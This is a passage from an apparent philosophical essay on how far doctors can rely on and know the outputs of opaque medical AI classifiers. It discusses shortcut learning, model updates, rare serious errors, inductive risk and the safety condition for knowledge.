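Work from 2025 and 2026 shows that shortcuts are still a problem, but does not give a general rate of how often they occur. A review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically usable COVID-19 imaging models, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names shortcuts as a major reason. It adds that more data does not necessarily help. *RoentMod* (2026) lists well-established sources of shortcuts in medical images, including markers that reveal the hospital or ward, signs of a patient's age, sex or size, and devices such as pacemakers and tubes. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that test scores often miss shortcuts because the test images usually contain the same misleading associations as the training images.

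*Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (2026) shows this in a controlled experiment. The researchers trained one network to detect disease from photoacoustic images, which are made using light and ultrasound, in a dataset where the imaging device was correlated with the patient's health. They trained another on data without that correlation. The first did well only on test data with the same correlation or a stronger one, and otherwise its AUC fell sharply. The second stayed stable throughout. Because the researchers controlled the correlation, the experiment is better evidence of what caused the failure than a comparison of two hospitals would be. It does not measure how often developers' data contain such a correlation by accident.

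Evidence about models that nobody has rigged is more mixed. Patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out, so a network can identify many of them by detecting the drain. An older study found an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model trained on both images and medical reports, and found only a small gap, 0.840 against 0.812. They still saw signs of shortcuts in how the model's confidence developed from layer to layer. But their labels were poor. They checked five images that a program had labelled as having no drain, and three contained one.

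For *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on X-rays from the NIH hospital and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. The networks could still rank patients by how likely they were to have each condition. The first network's average AUC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford. In Hanoi it rose from 0.829 to 0.893, probably because radiologists there had labelled the images more carefully. (The starting figures differ because Stanford and Hanoi had different sets of findings in common with the NIH.)

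Their yes-or-no answers were much less dependable. These networks give each image a score, and engineers choose a threshold above which the score counts as a "yes". With the NIH threshold, the first network detected 42% of edema cases (fluid in the lungs) at the NIH hospital but only 0.8% at Stanford, or one image out of 121, even though it still ranked edema cases well above others. Detection improved for some other conditions.

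This complicates the two-hypothesis example, because a test at a new site can reveal a failure without revealing its cause. A doctor who saw the classifier miss 120 cases out of 121 might conclude that it had learned a shortcut, when its scores were informative and the threshold was wrong for her hospital. In this case, she can tell the difference without seeing inside the network, by checking whether it still ranks patients correctly. Engineers can use local cases with known diagnoses to choose a new threshold.

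Another way to estimate the risk is to examine the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used networks designed to pick up particular shortcuts, such as differences in sharpness or contrast. If one of these "detectives" can separate positive from negative images, the dataset contains that shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public COVID-19 dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. It tests only for shortcuts that someone has built a detective for, so a dataset that passes may still contain others.

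The 30% should therefore be higher if the developers collected their images of sick and healthy patients from different places, and lower if both groups passed through the same scanners and the developers checked for obvious differences. The company knows these facts and could publish them, so a doctor who lacks them faces the kind of opacity that Müller calls shallow. Disclosure could show her that the training images did not contain some of the shortcuts she fears, though it would not tell her what the network learned.

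### More paths than anyone can test

John Symons and Jack Horner have an older argument about the limits of testing software in general. Programs contain branches, where the computer does one thing if a condition holds and another if it does not. A program with 100 independent branches has 2¹⁰⁰ possible paths, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Testing them all at a billion paths a second would take around 40 trillion years. A fault could lie on any path, so nobody can show by testing alone that the program has none.

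The statistical guarantee holds despite this argument. Ten thousand randomly chosen cases can follow at most 10,000 paths, but Hoeffding's inequality does not depend on how many paths exist. If faults on the untested paths together affected many patients, a random sample would very probably have included some of those patients. The number of paths does matter for the claims that a program never fails and that it will keep working when new conditions send it down paths that used to be rare.

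Being able to read the program helps with both. A programmer checking how it calculates a dose may see that 99 of the 100 branches affect only the layout of the screen. She can then dismiss nearly all the paths without testing them, because she can reason about what they have in common. Where nobody can do this, all the evidence about how the program behaves has to come from testing.

Neurons in a neural network also act a little like branches. In a common design, a neuron outputs zero whenever its weighted sum is negative, so 100 neurons could in principle be on or off in 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. But a branch in ordinary software can switch abruptly to a completely different action, while the output of such a network changes continuously as a neuron switches on. Engineers can therefore usually learn something about very similar images by testing one. There are exceptions. Grote and colleagues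 discuss attacks in which someone makes changes to the data that people cannot perceive, causing the model to make a grave error.

### Updates

Even a well-tested model may change, because the usual remedy for distribution shift is to retrain the model on recent data. The retrained version may give different outputs for the same image. Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for cases where experts cannot tell, by inspecting a model, why its current version gives a different output for an input than the previous version did. Ordinary opacity concerns only a single version.

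This difference can do harm even when the test score improves. Suppose the old classifier was right on 1,900 of 2,000 images and the new one is right on 1,920. The update might have corrected 20 errors and changed nothing else, or it might have corrected all 100 old errors and introduced 80 new ones in patients whom the old version had diagnosed correctly. The compatibility score, which Hatherley discusses, distinguishes these cases. It is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right, which is 100% in the first case and about 96% in the second.

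The difference matters to a radiologist who has learned when to overrule the classifier. If she knows the old version was weak on portable scans, she checks those herself and accepts the classifier's results on the rest. If an update moves the errors to other scans, she will waste effort checking the portable ones and accept the new mistakes. Hatherley cites a 2019 study by Bansal and colleagues in which updates disrupted people's understanding of a system's weaknesses. The joint accuracy of the people and the system dropped sharply until the people had learned the new weaknesses.

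Hatherley considers the objection that this is a double standard, since doctors also change their minds and medical guidelines change without every doctor knowing why. He replies that a human expert can answer questions about the change, that small updates can alter a model's behaviour dramatically, and that one model may affect millions of decisions. The number of people affected makes an error more harmful without making it more likely. The sensitivity to small updates bears most directly on belief, because it makes the old version's record weaker evidence about the new one.

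Hatherley also argues that testing the new version does not solve the problem, because what matters is how well the radiologist and the classifier perform together. This is a good objection to testing the classifier alone, but the hospital could measure how accurately radiologists diagnose patients with the new version's help. It could also run both versions on the same recent X-rays and tell the radiologists which kinds of patient now get different outputs. This comparison requires a copy of the old version, but not an explanation of either version.

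Frequent updates make such testing harder. The statistical guarantee applies only to the version the hospital tested, so every update needs a new test. If engineers reuse the same test images each month and keep only the updates that improve the score, they are again using the test to choose the model. A hospital whose model changes every month therefore needs a steady supply of new patients with confirmed diagnoses, or its accuracy figure will gradually stop describing the model its doctors use.

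## Rare serious errors and high stakes

Suppose the X-ray classifier's developers improve it until it is right on 9,990 of 10,000 test images. One more error would lower its accuracy from 99.90% to 99.89%, whether the classifier missed a faint shadow that radiologists disagree about or a pneumonia that filled a whole lung, because accuracy gives every error the same weight.

Humphreys thinks a single serious error can be enough to stop a model from counting as reliable, even if it barely changes the model's score. He calls such errors "statistically insignificant but serious". *Learning to Live with Strange Error* (Rathkopf and Heinrichs, 2023) retells an example from a talk he gave in 2020, in which a man called Roger identifies photographs of cubes and is nearly always right, but occasionally calls a cube a hippopotamus. Humphreys argues that this kind of mistake should undermine our confidence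 that Roger's beliefs about cubes are justified, and that the same goes for beliefs based on a neural network that makes such errors.

The argument is easiest to defend as a point about evidence. Suppose a doctor is 99% sure that a classifier has learned to recognise diseased lungs, and allows a 1% chance that it has learned something else that usually coincides with disease. Classifiers of the first kind make an absurd error on one image in a million, and classifiers of the second kind on one in a thousand. If she sees exactly one absurd error in 1,000 images, her probability that the classifier is of the second kind should rise from 1% to about 79%. That error greatly changes her view of how the classifier works, but she should expect more errors from now on only if classifiers of the second kind do worse on patients like hers.

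Humphreys gives no rule for deciding which errors are serious, and Durán leaves the decision to the relevant scientific community. "Serious" can mean either absurd or harmful. Calling a cube a hippopotamus is absurd but harmless, while confusing a suspect with a lookalike is understandable but could put an innocent person in prison. An error's absurdity is evidence about how the process that produced it works, but its harmfulness is not.

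### A suspect, a rocket and a patient

In one of Durán's examples, forensic experts use a face-recognition program that has an excellent record of identifying suspects. The program then picks out the wrong person. Durán sees no need for the experts to change their opinion of the program as long as DNA and other evidence can correct the mistake. The difficulty arises when there is no DNA and the program's output becomes the main evidence of guilt. The program is no less accurate then, but more depends on each output.

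The second example is a real one, the first Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 37 seconds after launch in 1996. Its guidance software failed when converting the rocket's horizontal velocity from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, because the value exceeded the 16-bit maximum of 32,767. Engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, where it had worked, without properly checking that it suited the new rocket's flight path. The code was not opaque, and Durán notes that formal verification, a mathematical check of the program, would have revealed the fault. The error was also not rare in the relevant sense, since the software would presumably have failed on every launch that followed the same path.

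The third example is NarxCare, a platform that US doctors use to judge whether a patient is likely to misuse opioids. WIRED's *The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?* (2021) describes Kathryn, a 32-year-old student with endometriosis who went to a Michigan hospital in severe pain. On her fourth day there, a staff member told her that her scores were very high and that she would get no more opioids. Her gynaecologist later dropped her as a patient, citing a NarxCare report. Kathryn eventually worked out that her scores were probably high because vets had prescribed opioids, sedatives and barbiturates for her two dogs, and pharmacies record such prescriptions under the owner's name. NarxCare's maker replied that pets' prescriptions very rarely raise a patient's scores.

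The reply illustrates Humphreys's point, because the rarity of the error did not help Kathryn. But NarxCare had no good record to begin with, so her case does not show that a single error can destroy one. WIRED reported that no peer-reviewed research had validated the system. The company's website and its answers to the magazine also disagreed about which data the risk score used, and outsiders could not check because the algorithm was secret. Pozzi (2023), in *Automated opioid risk scores*, criticises the indicators that such systems reportedly use, such as the number of specialists a patient has seen, because seriously ill people see more specialists.

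The company says that its scores should aid medical decisions and not replace them, but Pozzi thinks that isn't what happens in daily practice. In KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication*, a woman awaiting a hip replacement recalled a nurse practitioner telling her that her score was too high for him to give her narcotics. Staff who treat a score as final lose the chance to catch even mistakes that are easy to spot. One question about Kathryn's prescriptions might have been enough to catch the mistake in her case.

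### Durán's replies

Durán accepts that Humphreys has found a real problem, but thinks reliabilists can deal with it by asking what kind of failure produced the error. Some errors are *epistemic bad luck*. A reliable program occasionally fails at random, for example because of a temporary hardware fault, and people happen to be using it at the time. Nothing is wrong with the program in general, so its users may still regard it as reliable.

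Systematic errors need a different response. If conditions have changed, Durán proposes suspending trust, as with face recognition when people wear masks. He calls this *conditional reliability*. The guidance software could still have been considered reliable for Ariane 4 but not for Ariane 5.

Sometimes the evidence people used to judge the model is at fault. Durán's *anti-defeat clause* covers this case by letting a person keep treating something as a sign of reliability unless a better sign, also available to her, would lead her to stop believing the output. For instance, someone who trusted Wu and Zhang's network for spotting "criminals" would have to stop trusting it once she learned that theories of crime attribute it to social and economic causes instead.

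What the clause allows depends largely on which evidence counts as available. The Ariane engineers could have discovered the size of the numbers their software had to handle. But a doctor using an opaque classifier may have no way of discovering that it responds to a letter in the corner of the image. The clause then allows her to keep believing its outputs, because the classifier's opacity makes the evidence against her belief unavailable.

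Durán relies on debate among scientists and users to deal with errors that nobody has thought to look for, such as the dogs' prescriptions. This debate can overrule the other evidence about a model. He admits that his conditions probably won't cover every case. He also thinks Humphreys asks too much. Algorithms will inevitably make some serious mistakes, and if one were always enough to disqualify a source, hardly any program or doctor would keep a good reputation for long.

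### Running the model again

Durán proposes running the algorithm at least twice under similar conditions to separate bad luck from a systematic fault. If the same serious error appears each time, it is very unlikely to be bad luck. For example, if a hardware fault corrupts one run in 10,000, it will corrupt both of two independent runs only once in 100 million.

The X-ray classifier is deterministic, so it repeats every error it makes on a given image. Running it again can reveal a fault in the computer or in the transfer of the image, but it cannot separate the classifier's own errors into random and systematic ones, because they all count as systematic. That label is fair, but it covers both an error on one unusual image and an error on every patient with a pacemaker. The hospital would have to act on the pacemaker error but could ignore the other.

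A more useful test would vary the image. Durán's condition allows this because it covers similar inputs as well as identical ones. The radiologist could take a second X-ray of the same patient, or shift the first one slightly, and see whether the error persists. If it disappears in nearly every variant, the network probably makes this error only on a narrow range of images. However, she cannot be sure that she has varied the features the network responds to.

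Sometimes a failed run cannot be repeated. One of Durán's reviewers pointed out that nobody could relaunch the Ariane 5, and that it would be wrong to dismiss its loss as bad luck in any case. Durán replies that such a failure shows that people were relying on the wrong signs of reliability, and so falls under the anti-defeat clause. But Durán is judging the engineers' evidence after the accident, and they needed a reason before the launch to think that there was no such error.

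### How many clean tests it takes

Testing can rarely provide that reason. Suppose a model makes a serious error in a fraction p of cases. The chance that n randomly chosen cases contain no such error is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n trials without a serious error, 3/n is therefore a 95% upper bound on the error rate. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no serious errors would have been less than 5%.

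With 2,000 clean trials, the bound is 0.15%, or about one case in 670. To lower it to one in 100,000, the hospital would need about 300,000 clean trials. If it confirmed 200 diagnoses a day, this would take just over four years, during which nobody could update the classifier or replace the scanners. A single serious error would raise the number needed to about 474,000. By contrast, 2,000 images are enough to measure ordinary accuracy to within about a percentage point.

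The bound is the highest error rate that the trials fail to exclude, and the likely rate may be lower. A model with 2,000 clean trials might never make a serious error. People who can read a program may have good reason to think it never will, but with an opaque network they can only count trials. An engineer who compared the Ariane 5's expected velocity with the largest number the software could store would have learned more than from thousands of simulated Ariane 4 launches.

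Radiologists do not have a record of 300,000 error-free trials either. Their colleagues are still confident that a radiologist will not mistake a healthy lung for a broken leg, because they know a good deal about the kinds of mistakes people make.

### Errors no person would make

Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that people lack this background knowledge about neural networks. They call an error *strange* if it is both subtle and radical. An error is subtle if it results from a change in the input that people cannot notice or would consider irrelevant, and radical if it would strike people who knew the truth as wildly wrong. In a famous example, researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that it looked the same, and a network labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence. Strange errors also occur without anyone engineering them. Researchers have collected ordinary photographs from the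 internet that cause a standard network to make radical mistakes.

Rathkopf and Heinrichs attribute such errors to differences in what people and networks treat as similar. For a person, the second-best label for an elephant might be "hippopotamus". A network may rank labels so differently that its second-best label for a cube is one no person would consider. Since the triggers are also subtle, nobody can predict when such an error will occur or what it will be.

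Rathkopf and Heinrichs conclude that the frequency of errors does not alone determine how well justified a belief is. Suppose an oncologist is right in 950 cases out of 1,000 and an AI system in 990. The oncologist judges a patient eligible for chemotherapy, but the system classifies her as ineligible. A simple reliabilist would say that the system's classification is better justified. Rathkopf and Heinrichs reply that this ignores the nature and size of the system's errors.

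Their reply does not make the system's verdict less likely to be true. If the errors are independent and nothing else is known about the patient, the system is right in about 84% of such disagreements. A strange error on a yes-or-no question is no more false than an ordinary one. Strangeness matters to what we should believe when it is evidence of a hidden fault, and to what we should do when stranger errors cause more harm. It can even help, because a doctor who sees the label "hippopotamus" under a chest X-ray will ignore it, whereas she may miss a plausible mistake.

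Rathkopf and Heinrichs doubt that an error can be radical when the only possible answers are "disease" and "no disease", so the pneumonia classifier may be fairly safe from what they call strange error. They worry more about systems that choose among hundreds of diagnoses. They imagine one that diagnoses meningitis in a patient with a brain tumour because of some inscrutable pattern in the scan.

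Humphreys suggested accepting a model as reliable only if no input could make its output deviate from the truth by more than a fixed amount, with deviation measured by human judgments of similarity. Rathkopf and Heinrichs object that testing can never show that a model meets this condition, because the condition covers every possible input. They add that enforcing it would probably mean replacing some accurate models that make strange errors with less accurate ones that do not. They want careful analysis of errors and, eventually, a theory of what triggers the strange ones, rather than general distrust, which they consider as anthropocentric as general trust.

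### Easy questions and consistent answers

Much more capable systems still make errors that surprise people. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 large language models, general-purpose systems that can answer questions about text and images. The exam has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

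The best five models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, and each could solve every group at least some of the time. Kelly and colleagues calculated how often a model would get all four variants in a group right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. On this measure the five averaged only 85.8%. Some drop is inevitable, since small error rates add up over 16 attempts. If the top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had erred independently on 2.2% of attempts, it would have answered all 16 correctly for only 70% of the groups. Its score was 92.4%, so its errors must be concentrated on a few questions.

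Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from questions it got wrong only sometimes. Durán's rerun test can therefore tell some errors apart in these models, which it cannot do in the X-ray classifier. But an error that disappears on the second run may still reflect a stable tendency of the model, such as answering a question wrongly one time in six, and users should take that tendency into account.

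The errors are strange in one of Rathkopf and Heinrichs's two senses. In one group of four spatial reasoning variants, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same one, and the models made few errors on the other three, though people had checked that all four followed the same logic. Models and people also found different things hard. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while counting objects was among the easiest tasks for people and the hardest for models. But many of the wrong answers were not radical. In about 40% of the cases where a model failed a question, its answer was off by one or had a single wrong element, which someone checking it could easily miss.

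These figures do not measure how often the models fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered incorrectly. The people they tested, working without calculators or other tools, correctly answered 90.8% of the final version of the original questions, one from each group. The best models scored higher, so a preference for people on such tasks would have to rest on people's errors being more familiar.

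### Accepting a claim when mistakes do harm

How much the possibility of such errors matters depends on their consequences. Philosophers of science call the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one *inductive risk*. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that because no amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, scientists must decide how much is enough, and that they should require more when a mistake would be worse. For example, a claim that a drug is safe needs stronger evidence than a claim about the quality of belt buckles.

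Sullivan's *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* applies the idea to opacity. Sullivan asks when scientists may use a model to explain or understand something, not when a hospital may deploy it, and argues that higher stakes make opacity a bigger problem because scientists need more evidence on two points when a mistake would be worse. They must show that the patterns a model has found hold in the world, which takes evidence from outside the model (the *external* problem), and that people have correctly identified which patterns the model uses (the *internal* problem).

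Sullivan compares two networks that are about equally opaque. One distinguishes melanomas from harmless moles in photographs. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance can be a sign of cancer, so the patterns the network uses have strong outside support. The other classifies people as gay or heterosexual from photographs of their faces, and its developers took the results to support a theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation. That link is scientifically controversial, and people have used similar claims about faces to justify racism and eugenics. Researchers who examined which parts of the photographs the network used found that it relied heavily on make-up and hairstyle, which are not evidence about hormones.

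The controversial science and the role of make-up make the theory less likely to be true. The history of persecution doesn't affect how likely the theory is to be true, but it makes accepting the theory worse if it is false. Sullivan is right that all three are reasons to demand more evidence.

*How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem* (Sullivan 2022) describes a medical case in which the demand for more evidence may have saved lives. Researchers trained a network to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that those at low risk could recover at home. It was more accurate than the alternatives. But a more interpretable model, trained on the same data, had learned that patients with asthma were at *low* risk. Those patients had done well because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. The researchers inferred that the network had probably learned the same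 pattern, so they did not put it into use. Its accuracy score could not have revealed the problem, because the prediction was correct for patients who received the extra care. It would have been wrong if a doctor had relied on it to send them home.

### When a check is worth its cost

A simple rule shows how stakes affect whether to check an output before acting on it. Let p be the chance that the output is wrong, L the loss if someone acts on a wrong output, and C the cost of a check that would reveal the error in time. Acting without a check has an expected loss of p × L. The check is worth making when this exceeds C, that is, when p is greater than C/L.

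Suppose a melanoma classifier labels a mole "harmless", with a 1% chance of error. A biopsy costs $500, counting the discomfort and the small risk of complications, and the hospital values the loss from a missed melanoma at $500,000. A biopsy is therefore worthwhile when the chance of error is above 500/500,000, or 0.1%. The chance here is ten times that, so the doctor should order the biopsy.

Suppose a spam filter moves an email to the junk folder, also with a 1% chance of error. Glancing at the email takes two cents' worth of time, and losing a genuine one costs a dollar on average. The threshold is 2%, so the user should not check. But if she is waiting for a job offer worth $10,000 to her, and the email could well be that offer, the threshold falls to 0.0002% and she should check. The stakes depend on the particular case as well as on the type of model.

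Opacity affects how easily people can show that p is low enough, although it does not appear in the rule. Someone whose only evidence is n trials without an error needs n to be 3 × L/C to bring the 95% bound of 3/n down to C/L. That is 150 trials for the ordinary spam example and 3,000 for the mole. If L is a million times C, the number is three million, and testing alone is no longer a practical way to justify skipping the check.

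### Whether stakes change belief

The doctor and the email user each think there is a 99% chance that the output they see is right, but only the doctor has reason to check. She can firmly believe that a mole is harmless and still order a biopsy without being inconsistent. The biopsy doesn't show that she distrusts the classifier, either. If she would also order one after the same verdict from a colleague who is wrong equally often, she has no special doubt about the classifier.

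Rudner's argument seems to give stakes a larger role, because it applies to accepting a hypothesis as well as acting on it. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can state how probable each one is and leave the decision to whoever has to act. A doctor can often do this by telling her patient that the chance of cancer is about 1% and asking whether she wants the biopsy. But Rudner had anticipated this reply and objected that settling on a probability also means deciding to accept a claim, in this case that the chance of cancer is about 1%.

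Rudner's objection is partly reasonable for opaque models, whose error rates are hard to estimate. Somebody must decide when to stop investigating, and it is reasonable to investigate longer when a mistake would kill someone. Stakes can therefore influence what evidence a person has, and so indirectly what she believes, but they do not change what her present evidence supports. In the case of the misidentified suspect, the risk of convicting an innocent man is an excellent reason for a court to require other evidence, but not a reason to think the program is wrong more often than its record indicates. Some philosophers hold that stakes affect whether a person *knows* something, which is a separate question from how probable it is.

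High stakes, however, can turn a small difference in how confident we can be in two models into a difference in how we should treat them. Suppose a transparent and an opaque melanoma classifier are each wrong about 0.05% of the moles they label "harmless" in tests. After a careful inspection, the chance of a hidden defect is still 1% for the transparent classifier and 8% for the opaque one. A defect would raise the error rate to 1%, so the doctor should expect an error rate of about 0.06% from the transparent classifier and 0.13% from the opaque one. If a biopsy is warranted when the chance of error exceeds 0.1%, she should check the moles the opaque classifier labels "harmless" and accept the transparent one's labels. For two spam filters with the same error rates, the threshold for checking would be 2%, so it wouldn't matter which one was opaque.

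## Whether a user can know that a single output is right

A radiologist who accepts that the X-ray classifier is right 95% of the time can still wonder whether it is right about the patient in front of her. Accuracy is measured over many outputs, but she has to form a belief about one. Some philosophers think opacity matters here because it can prevent a doctor's justified, true belief in a model's output from being knowledge.

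The distinction comes from a 1963 paper by Edmund Gettier. In a standard example, which Vandenburgh retells, someone glances at a clock that shows 8:14, doesn't realize it has stopped, and believes that it is 8:14. Her belief is justified because clocks are usually right, and by chance it is also true. But she doesn't know the time, because the clock would have shown 8:14 whatever the time was.

### Evidence about a group

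Legal philosophers have a similar puzzle about statistics. *Merely Statistical Evidence and the Principle of Indifference* presents one version, in which a bus hits a pedestrian on a route with 100 buses, 80 run by the Blue Bus company and 20 by the Red Bus company. The only eyewitness could not tell which company's bus it was. There is an 80% chance that a blue bus was responsible, and civil courts normally require only that a claim be more likely than not. Yet most people think a court should not hold the Blue Bus company liable on this evidence alone.

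Raising the percentage does not obviously help. Thomson's *Liability and Individualized Evidence* discusses a version with two taxi companies. Teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe another of Thomson's cases, which has the same 95% figure as the X-ray classifier. Tice and another person both shoot at a man called Summers, and a single pellet kills him. Since 95% of the pellets were Tice's, it is 95% likely that Tice killed him. Many people would still hesitate to convict Tice of murder rather than attempted murder.

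Vandenburgh thinks some models provide evidence of this kind. If 2% of patients have a disease, a program that always outputs "no disease" is right 98% of the time, even though its output doesn't depend on any patient's condition. Training also rewards accuracy regardless of which features produce it.

The comparison does not fit every model. The number of blue buses has no connection with this crash, but the classifier processes an image of this patient's lungs. If it responds to signs of infection, its output is more like eyewitness testimony. If it responds to a letter in the corner of the image, the bus comparison fits. Because the classifier is opaque, the radiologist may be unable to tell which kind of evidence she has.

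### The safety condition

On one popular account, the beliefs in the clock and bus cases are not knowledge because they are not safe, in a sense unrelated to AI safety. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* lists Timothy Williamson, Duncan Pritchard and Ernest Sosa as the account's main defenders. They hold that a person knows something only if she could not easily have believed it falsely. Philosophers usually explain "easily" in terms of possible worlds, meaning ways things might have been. In Pritchard's version, the belief must be true in nearly all, if not all, of the nearby worlds where she forms it in the same way. The belief about the time is unsafe because the person could easily have looked at the clock a minute later. The belief about the Blue Bus company is unsafe because a red bus could easily have caused the crash without changing the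 statistics.

Much depends on which worlds count as nearby, and Vandenburgh shows that engineers cannot settle this by comparing images. If a patient had stood a few centimetres to the left, nearly every pixel of her X-ray might be different, even though the world would hardly have changed. If a hacker had replaced a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of a sick patient's, the world would be very different, but the classifier would have received the same image as it does from the sick patient.

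*Knowledge Under Threat* (2012) explains that Williamson does not think anyone can define the relevant similarity without relying on a grasp of what knowledge is. Safety is therefore not a neutral test. People who disagree about whether the radiologist knows her patient is ill may, for the same reason, disagree about which worlds are nearby.

Some philosophers deny that knowledge requires safety. In one counterexample, Judy is directing guests to a party in the house on the left, but has arranged for the party to move if Michael turns up. A guest who almost came disguised as Michael asks her the way. The guest seems to learn where the party is, though the same answer could easily have been false.

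### Vandenburgh's argument

Vandenburgh takes trusting an algorithm to mean treating its output as sufficient for belief. He appeals to the view that people should believe a claim, stop inquiring into it and act on it only if they know it is true. So a model is trustworthy only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct. Computational reliabilists require only justified belief, which need not be knowledge.

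The idea of safety makes this demand more concrete: an answer is safe if it could not easily have been wrong. Suppose a network correctly identifies a gull photographed against water. Engineers can test whether that answer was safe by replacing the gull with a warbler, a land bird, and keeping the water. If the output is still "gull", the original answer was unsafe, even though it was correct and even if the network is very reliable because gulls usually appear near water. DeGrave and colleagues did much the same when they edited X-rays to see what their COVID-19 networks relied on.

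On this argument, the outputs of a model that nobody understands may still be safe, so opacity does not itself prevent knowledge. It only makes it harder to find out whether the outputs are safe.

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) applies the idea of luck to language models that act correctly but explain their actions wrongly. It argues that such a model succeeds without the structure of a real skill. But a wrong explanation is weak evidence of luck. The choice-blindness experiments suggest that people also misdescribe the causes of their decisions, presumably including some good ones.

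### One model in two hospitals

The same model can let users know that an output is right in one place but not in another. Vandenburgh imagines a COVID-19 detector that reliably tells COVID-19 patients from healthy people but mistakes SARS, a related disease, for COVID-19. Suppose that at one hospital, 1 in 1,000 of the patients it labels "COVID-19" has SARS, and at another, 200 in 1,000 do. Doctors at the first hospital can know that a patient has COVID-19, but in Vandenburgh's view, doctors at the second cannot, even when the label is correct, because the patient could easily have had SARS and received the same label.

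He compares this with Goldman's example of a driver who passes through an area full of fake barns, which are only painted fronts, and happens to look at one of the few real ones. The driver's eyesight is as good as ever, but he doesn't know that he is looking at a barn.

The example may not need the concept of knowledge. The label is right 99.9% of the time at the first hospital and 80% of the time at the second, so a reliabilist who measures reliability at each hospital separately will also tell the second hospital's doctors to be careful.

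Vandenburgh suggests that a possibility counts as nearby if its probability, given the output, is above some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1% and applies to each possibility separately, and the 200 mistaken diagnoses come from 100 rare diseases with two patients each. No single disease reaches the threshold, so the outputs would count as safe although one in five was wrong. Treating all the diseases as one possibility avoids this result but requires a rule for grouping cases, and reliabilists face the same difficulty in the generality problem.

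### Irrelevant inputs and possible attacks

Safety is less demanding than requiring a model to use only relevant features. Vandenburgh shows this with a toy model that determines whether x is 0 or 1. It receives x and an irrelevant number y, also 0 or 1, calculates z = x + 0.3xy, and outputs "1" if z is greater than 0.5. Since z is 0 when x is 0, and either 1 or 1.3 when x is 1, the model is always right. Yet y enters the calculation, and a reasonable explanation of some outputs would list it as a factor.

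A radiologist who learns that the letter in the corner affects the classifier's calculations therefore has reason to investigate, but she needs to know whether the letter could change a diagnosis before she concludes that the classifier's outputs are unsafe.

Vandenburgh does not require models to withstand every possible attack either, only those that are likely where people use the model. Researchers have changed a network's answer by altering a single pixel, but people can be fooled too. A zoo could disguise mules as zebras without visitors noticing, but visitors to ordinary zoos still know they are looking at zebras because hardly any zoo does this. A hospital may be able to protect its classifier by securing its image files, without changing the network. This is much harder on social media, where anyone can post an image, so a model there may need to withstand attacks itself.

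### A doctor who cannot check

Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, give opacity a larger role. In their example, an AI system predicts the risk that a patient's breast cancer will return. Her doctor has evidence that the system is reliable, but the system is opaque, AI systems can malfunction, he cannot check the output, and the stakes are high. They argue that these facts together prevent him from knowing that the prediction is right. If his belief is true, they argue, it is true by luck, and luck is incompatible with knowledge. Many philosophers accept that principle, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* documents.

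Schmidt and colleagues support the argument with a condition they call Safety*, which depends on whether a belief could easily be false relative to the doctor's perspective. Suppose the system is working perfectly and was never close to failing. The doctor's belief is then safe in the ordinary sense, but it can still fail Safety*, because a broken system might have given him an equally plausible number and he can't see anything that would distinguish the two situations.

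The system might have malfunctioned, and the doctor cannot rule this out because the system is opaque and he cannot check its output. Waiting does not help much, because a 12% risk estimate may have been correct even if the cancer returns. High stakes plausibly limit which possibilities he may ignore, much as inductive risk affects how much evidence a scientist should demand. Anyone who thinks that stakes have no bearing on knowledge will have to decide whether possible malfunction, opacity and the inability to check are enough to prevent the doctor from knowing that the output is right.

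### Laboratory tests

Doctors surely know their patients' potassium levels from blood tests, yet all four factors in the argument seem to be present in these cases. A doctor may have no idea how the analyser works, it can malfunction, she cannot measure potassium herself, and a very high level can stop the heart. An argument that implied she could not know the level from the test would prove too much.

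Schmidt and colleagues' conclusion can still hold despite this comparison if the doctor's perspective includes what she knows about the laboratory. Red blood cells contain a lot of potassium, and if they burst in the tube, the reading is too high. Laboratories look for burst cells and attach a warning to affected results. They also run samples with known concentrations through the analyser. The doctor can often repeat the test. When a result arrives without a warning, she has good reason to dismiss the most common faults, although she could not detect them herself.

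But this reply implies that the model's opacity to the doctor matters less than the lack of checks by anyone else. A hospital could run the X-ray classifier every morning on images with known diagnoses. This would reveal many malfunctions, but not a shortcut that matters only for an unusual patient. Chemists understand how a potassium test works, so they can list many of the things that distort a reading. Nobody can write such a list for the classifier with the same confidence. Opacity therefore still matters, but mainly because it hides the ways an output could be wrong.

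### When knowledge is lost but the probability is not

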